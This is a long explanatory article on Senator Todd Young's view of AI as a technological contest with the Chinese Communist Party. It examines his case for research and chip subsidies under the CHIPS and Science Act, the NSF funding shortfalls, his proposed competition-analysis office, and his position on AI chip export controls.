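# Todd Young on artificial intelligence as a technological competition with China

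## Why Young treats AI as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party

Todd Young is a Republican who has represented Indiana in the United States Senate since January 2017. He sits on the Senate's Commerce and Intelligence committees and chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reports to Congress. In 2023 he ran the AI Insight Forums with the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and his fellow Republican Mike Rounds. At these long sessions, senators listened to AI executives and academics.

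Young holds that the United States should base its AI policy on its long contest with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China. He usually names the party as the rival rather than the country or its people, though he often just says "China". He has always seen the contest as broader than AI. He focused on chips first and has since added biotechnology, quantum computing and shipbuilding.

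### What he says is at stake

Young gave the fullest account of his reasons in January 2024, in a public conversation with Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. When the moderator opened by asking about the stakes, Young answered that "our very values and way of life are at stake", though he acknowledged that this might sound overwrought (CSIS transcript, *Global Technology Competition in the Age of AI*, 2024).

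Young starts with the historical claim that countries develop technology at different speeds, so their economies grow at different speeds, and that these gaps have led to gaps in military power and in success on the battlefield. In his argument, a country that falls behind becomes less able to defend its way of life. He gave no examples, and the claim is loose because it covers whole economies over long periods and leaves open how much a lead of a few months in one technology is worth.

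Young also sees the contest as one over prosperity because many modern technologies, including advanced chips and AI, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The work that makes the country safer also makes its firms more productive and its households richer. Young cites NASA as a precedent. Congress created it early in the Cold War for what he called, in retrospect, a modest amount of money, and he credits it with spurring an aerospace industry that now adds a trillion dollars a year to the economy.

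Any large rival that grew fast enough would raise the same military concern, and dual-use technology has benefits at home whoever the rival is. Young's focus on the CCP in particular comes from his claim that whoever builds a technology builds their values into it.

Bennet gave the example of Huawei. On the Intelligence Committee he had watched the Chinese company sell telecoms equipment around the world while the West had no competing product, and he said European countries were in effect embedding "Beijing's surveillance state" in their own infrastructure. Young put more weight on technical standards, the agreed specifications and tests that products must meet. If the United States and its partners share a set of standards, Chinese firms that want to sell in that very large market have to meet them, and the standards can extend rules on AI, privacy, bias and consumer protection to those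 firms. Young made the point more starkly a year later in a speech in Indianapolis. IBJ's *Sen. Young* (2025) quotes him warning that AI in other hands "could usher in an era of unchecked surveillance and random censorship". He compared letting the CCP "brand this technology" to letting the Soviet Union plant its flag on the moon.

This is the weakest step in the argument. In the same conversation, Bennet complained that American technology companies were "strip-mining our privacy" and had damaged children's mental health. If he is right, American technology doesn't automatically carry American values, and somebody has to write rules to ensure that it does. Young partly agreed. He said that Congress should adapt existing civil rights and consumer protection laws to AI, and that it had neglected some areas of policy and should return to them. On that reading, the values claim requires American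 rules as well as an American lead, and companies can't use it to argue against regulation by Congress.

Young also wants the country to use the contest "to become a better version of ourselves", and he described giving ordinary Americans a stake in the outcome as the endgame. In practice he means jobs in a technology economy, for technicians as well as people with doctorates, and in states like his own. This is politically useful because it gives voters with no interest in Huawei a reason to care. It also makes it harder to tell how much the rivalry itself drives his policies. A Republican senator would probably want some of them even if China were no rival, including the forgiving tax rates and inviting regulatory climate that he listed among the lessons of the Cold War.

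Young expects the competition with China to last a generation or longer. He and Bennet sponsored a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would regularly compare American strengths and weaknesses in technology with those of rivals, an exercise known as net assessment. Young pointed out that the House's existing committee on China was temporary, and said the country would need this kind of analysis for at least a generation, "perhaps in perpetuity".

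### The Tech Power Playbook

Young turned these ideas into a program in February 2025. In *A Tech Power Playbook for Trump 2.0*, an essay for *The National Interest*, Young (2025) advised the new Trump administration to take "a systematic and sustained approach" to technology. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, drew attention to the essay's main proposals. In *Todd Young's AI Playbook*, Strain (2025) quotes Young asking how to bring the countries that share in new technology into an ecosystem that follows "Western rules, values, and interests".

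The playbook is a football one. At a CSIS event in January 2026, according to the Indianapolis radio station WIBC, Young divided it into offense, defense and special teams, the last being the players who come on for kicks. (WIBC's wording needs some care. The station also has him urging the country to move past "unemotional review", which is probably a mishearing, since an unemotional review is close to what he asks for everywhere else.)

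By offense, Young means government investment in technologies that are still too risky for private investors, "so that the private sector can step in" later. This is industrial policy, government spending or rules meant to build up chosen industries. In the essay, Young defends it by arguing that American capital markets are the best in the world but "are not optimized for the types of investments needed", especially while the CCP backs its own firms. He therefore asked Congress to fully fund the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded chip manufacturing and authorized more research. An authorization only permits spending up to a limit, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

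His defense includes export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or technologies to certain countries or buyers, and the protection of American infrastructure against manipulation by adversaries. The special teams are alliances in which friendly countries pool money and expertise to train workers and keep a single failure from stopping the whole chip supply chain. Young also adds a market for technology built on shared values, including privacy, safety and freedom of speech, with "a high barrier to entry" for products from "countries of concern".

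Young had made most of his 2025 argument by January 2024, before he adopted the football terms. When the moderator asked him then what should replace the Cold War strategy of containment, he named a dynamic economy with public investment in its people, a network of allies, and a policy of "starving" authoritarian state-capitalist economies of critical inputs such as leading-edge chips.

### Trade with allies, and China as the exception

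Young's use of standards depends on the size of the market they cover. A Chinese firm will put up with American privacy rules if it must follow them to sell to most of the world's rich economies, but it has much less reason to if following them only gives it access to the United States. Trade with allies is therefore part of how his plan works.

Young also disagrees with much of Washington about trade. In the CSIS conversation he said that Americans' belief in trade should not change in general, and that he regarded China as "an exception to what is otherwise a very healthy and important force". That belief rests on comparative advantage, the idea that countries gain when each makes what it can make relatively cheaply and buys the rest. Young treats China as an exception because he sees its economy as a tool of a state that intends to undermine the system it trades in. He still does not call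 for ending all trade with China. He said that some Americans will always want to trade with it and should be able to trade certain goods and services.

The moderator pressed Young on funding. JW Insights, a Chinese consulting firm, had estimated China's subsidies to its chip industry at about $64 billion a year, more than the roughly $50 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act was to provide over five years. Young replied that the two figures would never match and didn't need to, because the United States has deeper capital markets and a "constellation of allies and partners". He recognized that this argument depends on the allies' cooperation. He called the failure to open up more trade "the one major infirmity of the current policy" and said the government, then under Joe Biden, had gone in the opposite direction.

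In the essay, Young asked the Trump administration to negotiate new free trade agreements that would support the technology sector, including semiconductors, and to make digital trade a core part of future negotiations. He cited Trump's first-term deals with Mexico, Canada and Japan as models. By May 2026, he had turned to tariffs, telling a Republican policy group that they were an effective negotiating tool but that broad ones raise costs and can weaken the manufacturers and farmers they are meant to protect (The Ripon Society, 2026). He called Canada and Mexico "essential partners in competing with China". He was also promoting two bills, the STRATEGIC Minerals Act and the Digital Trade Promotion Act, and preferred narrow, quick agreements with trusted countries where a full trade treaty would take too long.

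This position is in some tension with Young's warning to the Ripon audience that if others can cut off an essential input, "then dependence itself becomes a vulnerability". On its face, that warning applies to chips from a friendly country too. His answer is to spread the risk. At CSIS's *Securing the Edge* (2026), the January event where he used the football scheme, he said that the CHIPS and Science Act was "more of a foreign policy plan" than a domestic one. MeriTalk's *Senators say better investment global cooperation can win the AI race* quotes him as saying "our goals were never to become independent of other countries". He wants the allies to map the weak points in their supply chains together and build in spare capacity before the next crisis. He leaves open how much dependence on a friendly country is too much.

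### What changed by 2026

Young's core argument barely changed between the 2024 conversation and his 2026 speeches. He still wants public investment, controls on what China can buy, and allies. But in January 2026 he spent more of his time on obstacles at home: slow permits, the energy that data centers need, and unclear rules. According to MeriTalk, he said investment will stop if investors can no longer work out their "hurdle rate", the minimum return they require before funding a project. He still raised the values he had discussed in 2024, but much of the talk was about building things faster.

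In the May speech, Young broadened his argument again, describing AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as the defining geopolitical contests of the century before turning to shipbuilding. He said the United States had built one ocean-going vessel the year before, while China could build over a thousand. He called for "a unified national economic strategy" and emphasized the role of government most when he said, "The markets will not solve this alone. We need to set the parameters."

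Young, a Republican, had made much the same argument for a government role years before. In *Sen. Young*, a Breaking Defense interview given while a bipartisan bill on the technology race was still gathering support, he acknowledged that some people thought government should not be involved, but said private firms and venture capital were "not up to shouldering this task" on their own. In January 2024 he warned against a "visceral small-L libertarian impulse" never to invest in government. The number of industries he applies this argument to has changed.

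Asked in May about Trump's coming visit to China, Young did not object to talks. He wanted no bad deals, a firm focus on critical minerals and supply chains, and good news on Taiwan and the jailed publisher Jimmy Lai. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 24, asking for formal discussions between the National Security Council and AI developers about the threats AI poses. He warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids. His case now included the dangers of AI itself as well as the danger of losing to China.

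### Did technology companies sell him the race?

Some critics think the framing came from people with a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have used the race with China to win contracts and fend off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (Thibaut, 2025) also describes technology executives using the rivalry to argue against regulation and antitrust.

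Young was already describing a contest with the Chinese Communist Party before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he cannot have picked up the framing from the campaigns that AI companies ran after the release. In August 2022, after Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, Young told Indiana readers in *America on Offense Against Chinese Communist Party* that "America went on offense against the Chinese Communist Party". He had worked for years on the bill under its earlier names, the Endless Frontier Act and the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act. While Congress was still preparing to negotiate the final text, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies hosted him for a discussion of the party's threats to the American economy and national security.

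The dates don't rule out earlier influence on Young, though. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Young also entered the Senate in 2017, so his time there includes no clear period before these fears began. Chipmakers, who play little part in Transformer's story, had the most direct interest in the subsidies he was working on. A senator and a lobbyist can also react to the same Chinese plan without either persuading the other. Settling the matter would take evidence about who met Young and what they told him.

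A belief's origin is also weak evidence of whether it is true, and Transformer has a better argument. It says China's main AI plan never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries, so Washington is in a race with a country pursuing a different goal. This is a strong objection to the view that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, but a much weaker one to Young's position, since he made no such claim in 2024. He was worried about growth, productivity and whose equipment other countries buy, and a China that puts AI into every factory is close to the rival he describes.

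The complaint about consequences is harder for Young to answer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Young did not write that opening, but those people would find his line about the flag on the moon at least as hard to explain.

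## Public money for research and chips

The CHIPS and Science Act began as a research bill with no money for chip factories. Keith Krach, an under secretary of state in the first Trump administration, brought the idea to Young and Chuck Schumer in October 2019, and the two senators introduced the bill in May 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act. It would have created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the non-medical research at American universities. *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, a July 2024 ChinaTalk interview, gives the directorate's original budget as $100 billion over five years.

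### From Endless Frontier to CHIPS and Science

The first version died in committee. Young and Schumer introduced a new version in April 2021 that authorized about $110 billion over five years. Roughly $100 billion of that was for research, commercialization and training in fields such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and the rest was for regional technology hubs and a program to deal with supply-chain crises. The bill grew into the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, which the Senate passed 68–32 that June. Senators also merged in a separate bill from John Cornyn and Mark Warner, with about $52 billion for the chip industry. The directorate lost most of its planned money in the process, and ChinaTalk complained at the time that the directorate's share had become "a rounding error".

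The House passed its own version, and the two chambers spent months reconciling the bills. The Senate passed the result, the CHIPS and Science Act, 64–33 in July 2022. Its headline figure was about $280 billion, but the act appropriated only $52.7 billion, nearly all of it for chips. That included $39 billion in factory subsidies and about $13 billion for chip research and training. Chipmakers also got a 25 percent tax credit. The science provisions allowed later Congresses to give NSF up to $81 billion over five years. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, puts the new directorate's share of that at $20 billion, a fifth of the original plan. The yearly limits in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) add up to only $16.3 billion.

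Young promoted the bill to Republicans as a way to beat the Chinese Communist Party. It helped that he could say he had worked on it with senior people in Trump's State Department. The Democratic caucus held 50 Senate seats in 2021, so at least 18 Republicans must have voted for that year's bill. Seventeen voted for the final act, including their leader, Mitch McConnell. Support was much weaker among House Republicans, 24 of whom voted for the act and 187 against.

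It is hard to tell how many of those votes were due to competition with China. The United States was also short of chips, and more than 100 chief executives signed an industry letter asking for the money. The Republican governors of Ohio and Texas, where Intel and Samsung were planning large plants, backed the bill too. Some Republicans took Young's premise further than he did. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wanted to deny grants to companies with financial ties to China, but the Senate set aside his amendment 55–40. The final law was less strict than Rubio's proposal, but it tightened security rules for sensitive research and barred subsidized companies from making advanced chips in China for ten years.

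### Why the research money did not follow

The act itself provided the chip money, so the Commerce Department could award it without another vote. NSF had to go back to the appropriations committees every year. Research funding fell short immediately. In fiscal year 2023, three research agencies received $19.6 billion of the $22.4 billion the law authorized, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. NSF's shortfall then grew much larger.

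| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Not settled |

Over the three completed years in the table, Congress provided about $27 billion of a possible $50 billion. The White House requested far less for 2026, $3.9 billion. For 2027, the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026) requests about $3.4 billion for the agency's research account, less than half of what the account received the year before. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that House appropriators have backed a 20 percent cut to NSF, while the Senate's draft would give it a small increase. Congress has until December 11 to decide on funding for 2027, the last year the act's authorizations cover.

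The Senate figure is $8.8 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, justifies NASA's budget by the race against China to the Moon, and NSF's by the need to stay at the forefront of fields such as AI and quantum science. So Republican appropriators treat competition as a reason to spend, though they haven't used it to justify doubling NSF's budget.

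Young blames partisanship for the funding shortfall. He told ChinaTalk that Democrats had mostly supported the science money, Republicans had mostly doubted it, and he was one of "a handful" of vocal Republican supporters. But the shortfalls predate the current partisan split. The Congressional Research Service counts four laws since 2002 that authorized rising budgets for NSF, all partly out of worry about American competitiveness, and appropriations fell short each time. After inflation, NSF's 2025 budget was only $195 million larger than its 2003 budget. Congress responded to Young's warnings about China as it had to earlier warnings about foreign competition, by authorizing more money and then appropriating less than it had authorized.

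The shortage also changed how the new directorate affects the rest of the agency. Widder, who has spent his career making the case for NSF, compares 2024 with 2026, when its research account was the same size. The technology directorate grew 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates, including computing, lost $860 million between them. He says the technology directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of that loss, and most of the rest went to other parts of the agency. Congress had told NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, so the agency made this choice itself. Young had designed the directorate as an addition to basic research, but without new money it competes with basic research for funds.

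### Young's case for paying

Young's main fiscal argument, which he made to ChinaTalk, concerns the ratio of government debt to gross domestic product. Republicans who worry about the debt want to cut spending, which reduces the numerator. Young wants them to "grow the denominator" as well, by funding research that makes the economy larger.

If a country that owes $100 and produces $100 a year borrows another $1 for research, its ratio of debt to GDP rises to 101 percent. Leaving interest aside, the ratio returns to 100 percent only when the research has raised yearly output by $1. Few projects do that quickly, but a discovery can raise output for decades, and the extra output brings in taxes that reduce the debt. The effect on the ratio therefore depends on the rate of return, which Young called "off the charts" without giving a figure. He also pointed out that research spending is itself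 a component of GDP, but this is a weaker argument, because spending on a road that nobody uses also counts toward GDP. He could have added that cutting NSF would barely change the ratio, since the agency costs about $9 billion a year and the federal debt is tens of trillions.

In March 2025 he made the security case for federal research funding in a Washington Post article, *Funding for R&D isn’t a gift to academia*, written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Young and Pottinger (2025) opened with Trump's goals of winning the AI race, reaching Mars and keeping military dominance, and argued that federal research had given the country its lead. They wrote that China's public research spending had grown 16-fold since 2000 and that Beijing had just announced a further 8.3 percent increase for science and technology. An Indianapolis paper reprinted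 the article as *Funding R&D at universities is vital to national security*.

Those figures are better evidence of how fast China's spending has grown than of how it compares with American spending. China started from a low base in 2000, and the op-ed says the United States still spends more in total. The op-ed also argues, as the Tech Power Playbook did a month earlier, that private investors neglect some strategic technologies, especially where Beijing's subsidies to competitors discourage American firms from investing.

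Young and Pottinger asked for enough money for basic and applied science in the yearly appropriations, and for lighter regulation so that discoveries made in American laboratories become products made in American factories. Congress refused most of the cuts Trump proposed for 2026. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026) credits the appropriations committees, which it says never stopped defending the agency, so it is unclear how much Young's argument added.

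### Matching China's chip subsidies

The CSIS moderator cited an estimate of $64 billion a year for Chinese chip subsidies, about six times the American average of $10.5 billion a year ($52.7 billion spread evenly over five years). Adding the tax credit, which forecasters expected to cost about $24 billion, raises the American average to about $15 billion a year, and the Chinese estimate is then roughly four times as large. The Chinese figure also includes spending by provincial and city governments, while state spending is missing from the American one.

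Young replied that the spending was "enough for now", because the act had already brought in over $200 billion of private investment. According to CSIS, he credited both the money and the signal that Congress sent by passing the law. If the figure is right, companies were committing nearly four dollars for every public dollar in the chip program.

It is unclear how much of the $200 billion the act caused. Chips were scarce and demand was growing, so some companies would surely have built something without it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, had agreed to a $12 billion American project in May 2020, more than two years before the act, though it may already have hoped for government help. A company that plans to apply for a subsidy also has good reason to announce its project after the law passes and to describe it generously. The announced projects were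 still only plans, and by March 2024 analysts were counting $160–200 billion of projected investment while reporting slow grants and a shortage of skilled workers.

The figure is also not an answer to the moderator's question, which was about public money in both countries. Chinese chipmakers invest private money too, and a fair comparison would include it. Young came close to conceding this when he said the comparison was apples and oranges. His better point was that a subsidy should be judged by what gets built because of it, though in January 2024 it was too early to do that.

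### An office to measure the gap

Young told ChinaTalk that he first learned how far the United States had fallen behind in chipmaking from national security officials he happened to meet at social gatherings, and then heard about it again in a classified briefing. He said there was "no systematic way" for him to find out how serious the problem was or how other countries compared.

The Office of Global Competition Analysis was meant to fill that gap. Warner, Bennet and the Republican Ben Sasse proposed it in June 2022. In their one-page summary, *The American Technology Leadership Act*, they explained that the Pentagon compares American battleships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but nobody does the same for AI or quantum computing. A year later, Young joined Bennet and Warner on a new version. According to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology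 Competitiveness* (2023), published by Young's office, the new office would combine intelligence with commercial data, because keeping the two separate had left the government blind to its position in 5G and semiconductors.

The U.S. Senate's *Global Technology Leadership Act* would create an office to compare countries' research capacity, scientific workforces, access to venture capital, ability to scale up manufacturing, and strength of supply chains, and to assess whether other countries can buy American technology. The office would track how fast each technology is changing and look for dangerous dependence, including American dependence on foreign technology and other countries' dependence on a rival's. It could request data from any executive agency, subject to privacy and secrecy rules, and would publish unclassified versions of its analyses for other agencies where possible. An outside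 research center would do much of the work. The bill authorized $20 million for the first year, less than 0.05 percent of what Congress had just provided for chips.

Bennet wanted the analysis to continue whichever party held the White House, but the bill let three senior presidential advisers set the office's priorities. A president who disliked a finding could therefore direct the office to other subjects. Young also admitted to CSIS that the weakness in chips was "pretty obvious", at least in hindsight. He expected the office to prove useful in fields where the problem was harder to see.

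The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, where Young sits, on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Young has since introduced a narrower bill. According to PolicyRisk's *S3288*, it would require the director of national intelligence to write a strategy for collecting intelligence on emerging technologies and sharing it with other agencies. That would help with the secrecy problem but would not require a regular comparison of American strengths with China's.

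The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Young chairs, has drafted a related bill. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), which still needs sponsors, would write into law the technology-assessment office at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Young told ChinaTalk that Congress had been wrong to abolish an earlier such body, the Office of Technology Assessment. The draft would give Congress better technical advice on request, whereas the 2023 bill would have produced an ongoing comparison with rivals.

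### Shared computing for researchers

The CREATE AI Act applies Young's case for public research to AI. Academic researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies use, and the bill would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource to provide them with shared computing and data. NSF already runs a pilot, which was one of the few items on which House and Senate appropriators nearly agreed for 2026. The Senate committee directed $30 million to it and the House committee $25 million.

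These sums are small. X-Labs, a new program in NSF's technology directorate, offers a single team $10 million to $50 million a year, according to Widder. The bill was still pending in May 2026, when *Young at Ripon Society* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, listed it among three technology bills he had introduced. The pilot can continue without the bill, but only as long as appropriators and NSF choose to fund it.

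### The case against industrial policy

A free-market critic can accept everything Young says about the Chinese Communist Party and still oppose the subsidies. Investors who back the wrong factory lose their own money and stop, but when the government does so, the company, its workers and their senators all have reasons to ask for more. Subsidies also go partly to plants that companies would have built anyway, and they draw engineers and capital away from industries without a lobby. China can usually outspend the United States, so trying to match its subsidies means competing in a way that favors Beijing and giving up some of the market discipline that Young counts as an American advantage. The security argument also sets no obvious limit on which industries to subsidize. Young's list keeps growing, and the office that might have told Congress which of them needed help doesn't exist.

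Research spending faces a separate objection. In July 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* argued that scientific productivity had slowed even as research investment grew, and blamed dependence on a few old institutions and incentives that reward conformity. If that is right, giving the same institutions more money may achieve little. Another possibility is that discoveries have become harder to make, in which case keeping up the pace would take more money.

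Young argues that research is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily charge them all. A company that pays for a basic discovery bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit, so companies fund too little of it. He told ChinaTalk that even the free-market economist Milton Friedman had embraced this kind of spending, though he didn't say where Friedman had done so. Apart from fundamental research, Young did not expect AI to need much government money. That exception leaves room for a lot of spending, since the Senate AI roadmap he helped write called for tens of billions of dollars a year for AI.

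The public-goods argument works well for NSF but not for a chip factory, whose owner can charge for every chip. For factories, Young has to rely on national security. A phone maker saves money by buying its chips from Taiwan, and it doesn't pay for the damage to the rest of the country if a war stops the shipments. No single buyer has enough reason to keep a spare factory running at home, so the government may have to pay for one. This security argument would justify enough capacity to get through an interruption, which could be well short of a full domestic industry. It also depends on how likely an interruption is, whereas the public-goods case for basic research would hold even if China were friendly. Congress put $39 billion into factories on the security argument and has yet to provide most of the increase it authorized for research.

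## Limits on chip sales and on Chinese researchers

Young's spending plans are meant to speed up American progress, while export controls are meant to slow China's. The Commerce Department requires licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China and restricts sales of the machines Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. A ban on chip sales alone would leave Chinese buyers dependent on domestic chipmakers, and the limits on machines make it harder for those chipmakers to meet the demand.

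In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, David Feith (2026), a former State Department official, gave the usual reason for concentrating on chips. He said that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and capable AI companies, but that computing power is likely to decide the contest. A developer with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. On this view, the controls can succeed without stopping Chinese AI if they keep Chinese developers short of chips.

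### Denying "critical inputs"

At the January 2024 event, the CSIS moderator asked both senators whether they supported the Biden administration's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Bennet said he definitely did. Young said he was building on "statements with which I agree", then spent most of his answer defending trade. He said the government could restrict exports of high-tech and dual-use components to a state-capitalist regime, and Americans could still trade robustly and adjust as risks changed.

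Young wanted to deny China critical inputs such as leading-edge chips, but he didn't say what makes an input critical. The newest chips clearly count, but it's unclear whether chips a generation or two old do. Most of the later argument in Washington has been about those older chips.

Young also wanted the government to enforce the rules properly. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had complained that her budget for analysis and enforcement was flat, or falling after inflation, while export controls had become one of the busiest areas of security policy. Young called enforcement one of the government's "critical functions". He cited a report by Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that recommended both investing in the department's capabilities and finding savings there.

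### His record on Nvidia's sales and the chip bills

In April 2025 the Trump administration treated sales to China of the H20, an older Nvidia chip, as a security risk, but by July it had decided to allow them. Senator Warner (2025) and other senior Democrats wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to object. In December Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, the second most powerful chip Nvidia was then making, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*.

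Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had issued a first H200 license by March 2026. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators that no H200s had gone to China. In *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026), Senator Chris Coons pressed him to clarify that answer. By November, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, Indiana's other Republican senator, were alleging that Nvidia had approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. Some of the buyers had reported links to the Chinese military, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, so it is unclear how many arrived.

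Young does not appear to have taken a public position on the H20 or H200 sales. His general support for export controls doesn't show where he stands on them, because the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan also called for stricter controls. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed him about China in October 2025. His office's summary of the interview, *Young Joins “Threat Status” to Discuss U.S.-China Competition*, covered rare earths, biotechnology and shipbuilding but did not mention chip exports. Young and Indiana's other senator, Jim Banks, both spoke at a technology forum in Washington in March 2026. According to Banks' *Young and Banks* (2026), Young talked about biotechnology, while Banks argued that American customers should get priority for American-made chips.

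Congress has meanwhile been trying to write tighter controls into law, mainly through five bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Lead Senate sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | Tom Cotton (R) |
| GAIN AI Act | Restrict sales to China and other embargoed countries while American demand is unmet | Jim Banks (R) |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the government control foreign use of American chips through the cloud | Dave McCormick (R) |
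| MATCH Act | Ban sales of important chipmaking machines to China and press allies to do the same | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most capable chips to China and give Congress notice of other licenses | Jim Banks (R) |

Young is not on the available sponsor lists for any of the five bills. The most complete list is on PRIA's bill tracker page *Chip Security Act*, which shows 21 cosponsors, 12 of them Republicans, the last of whom joined in June 2026. PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists five cosponsors as of May, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales* lists five for GAIN AI. Young was not an original sponsor of the MATCH Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4281*, 2026) or the Remote Access Security Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 3519*, 2025), though he could have joined either later.

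Young's votes don't show where he stands on chip limits either. The Senate passed GAIN AI in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, so a vote for the bill reveals little about a senator's view of that part. Supporters then failed to get it into the final package, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reported, but that vote didn't involve senators. The same ambiguity may arise with the Senate's next defense bill, which Banks says includes AI OVERWATCH and measures from Cotton, McCormick and Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

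Young isn't on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. That may help explain why he hasn't cosponsored the five bills, but it can't be the only reason. Schumer, who wrote the CHIPS and Science Act with Young, isn't on the committee either and has cosponsored three of them. Joining Schumer and Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee on which Young sits, wouldn't isolate Young in his party. By late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a veto-proof majority for tighter controls as possible.

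In August 2026 Mark Warner, who had worked with Young on the plan for a competition-analysis office, introduced four more export-control bills with the Republican Jon Husted. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) names only those two as introducing the bills, so Young did not lead the effort, though he may have signed on since. Two of the bills resemble measures he has called for. One would require a yearly comparison of China's AI chips, factories and models with those of the United States and its partners. The other would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service. Young told ChinaTalk in 2024 that agencies needed more flexible hiring to attract AI experts. A third bill would extend the deadline for bringing smuggling cases from five years to ten, and the fourth would order a review of whether blacklisted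 Chinese companies can get restricted products through their American affiliates.

### Whether the controls help or backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that blocking his company from China surrenders the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals, whose products he says can now do much of what Nvidia's do. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Huawei then has more money for its next design, and programmers get used to writing software for its chips. If Washington later lifted the ban, those programmers would have less reason to switch back to Nvidia, which would also have lost years of Chinese revenue that it could have spent on research.

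Feith told the Banking Committee that the gap is widening, in significant part because of the controls. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huang said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race" and soon afterward that it was "nanoseconds behind". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued in congressional testimony (FDD, 2026) that China's leaders and AI developers are much less confident than Huang's remarks suggest, and are struggling with a large and growing American lead in computing.

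Feith's figures compare single chips. If one Nvidia chip does the work of five from Huawei, a Chinese company can in principle match an American data center by installing five times as many chips and using more electricity. China has enough energy to do this but needs factories that can make that many good chips, so the limits on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than the limits on chips. The MATCH Act would tighten the limits on machines by banning sales to China of one important class of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US expanded its own rules on foreign-made equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. That deadline would put pressure on the same allies Young wants to bring into a trading bloc.

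The ratio also can't show how Huawei would have done if it had competed with Nvidia at home all along. It might have sold fewer chips and learned less.

Smuggling is evidence both for and against the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Buyers would have little reason to risk buying smuggled computers if Huawei's chips were good enough for them, which weakens Huang's claim about Chinese substitutes. But smuggling also makes the controls less effective. American law bars exports to Russia for military use too, yet in August Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module inside a new Russian cruise missile. Both cases seem to strengthen Young's 2024 argument for funding enforcement.

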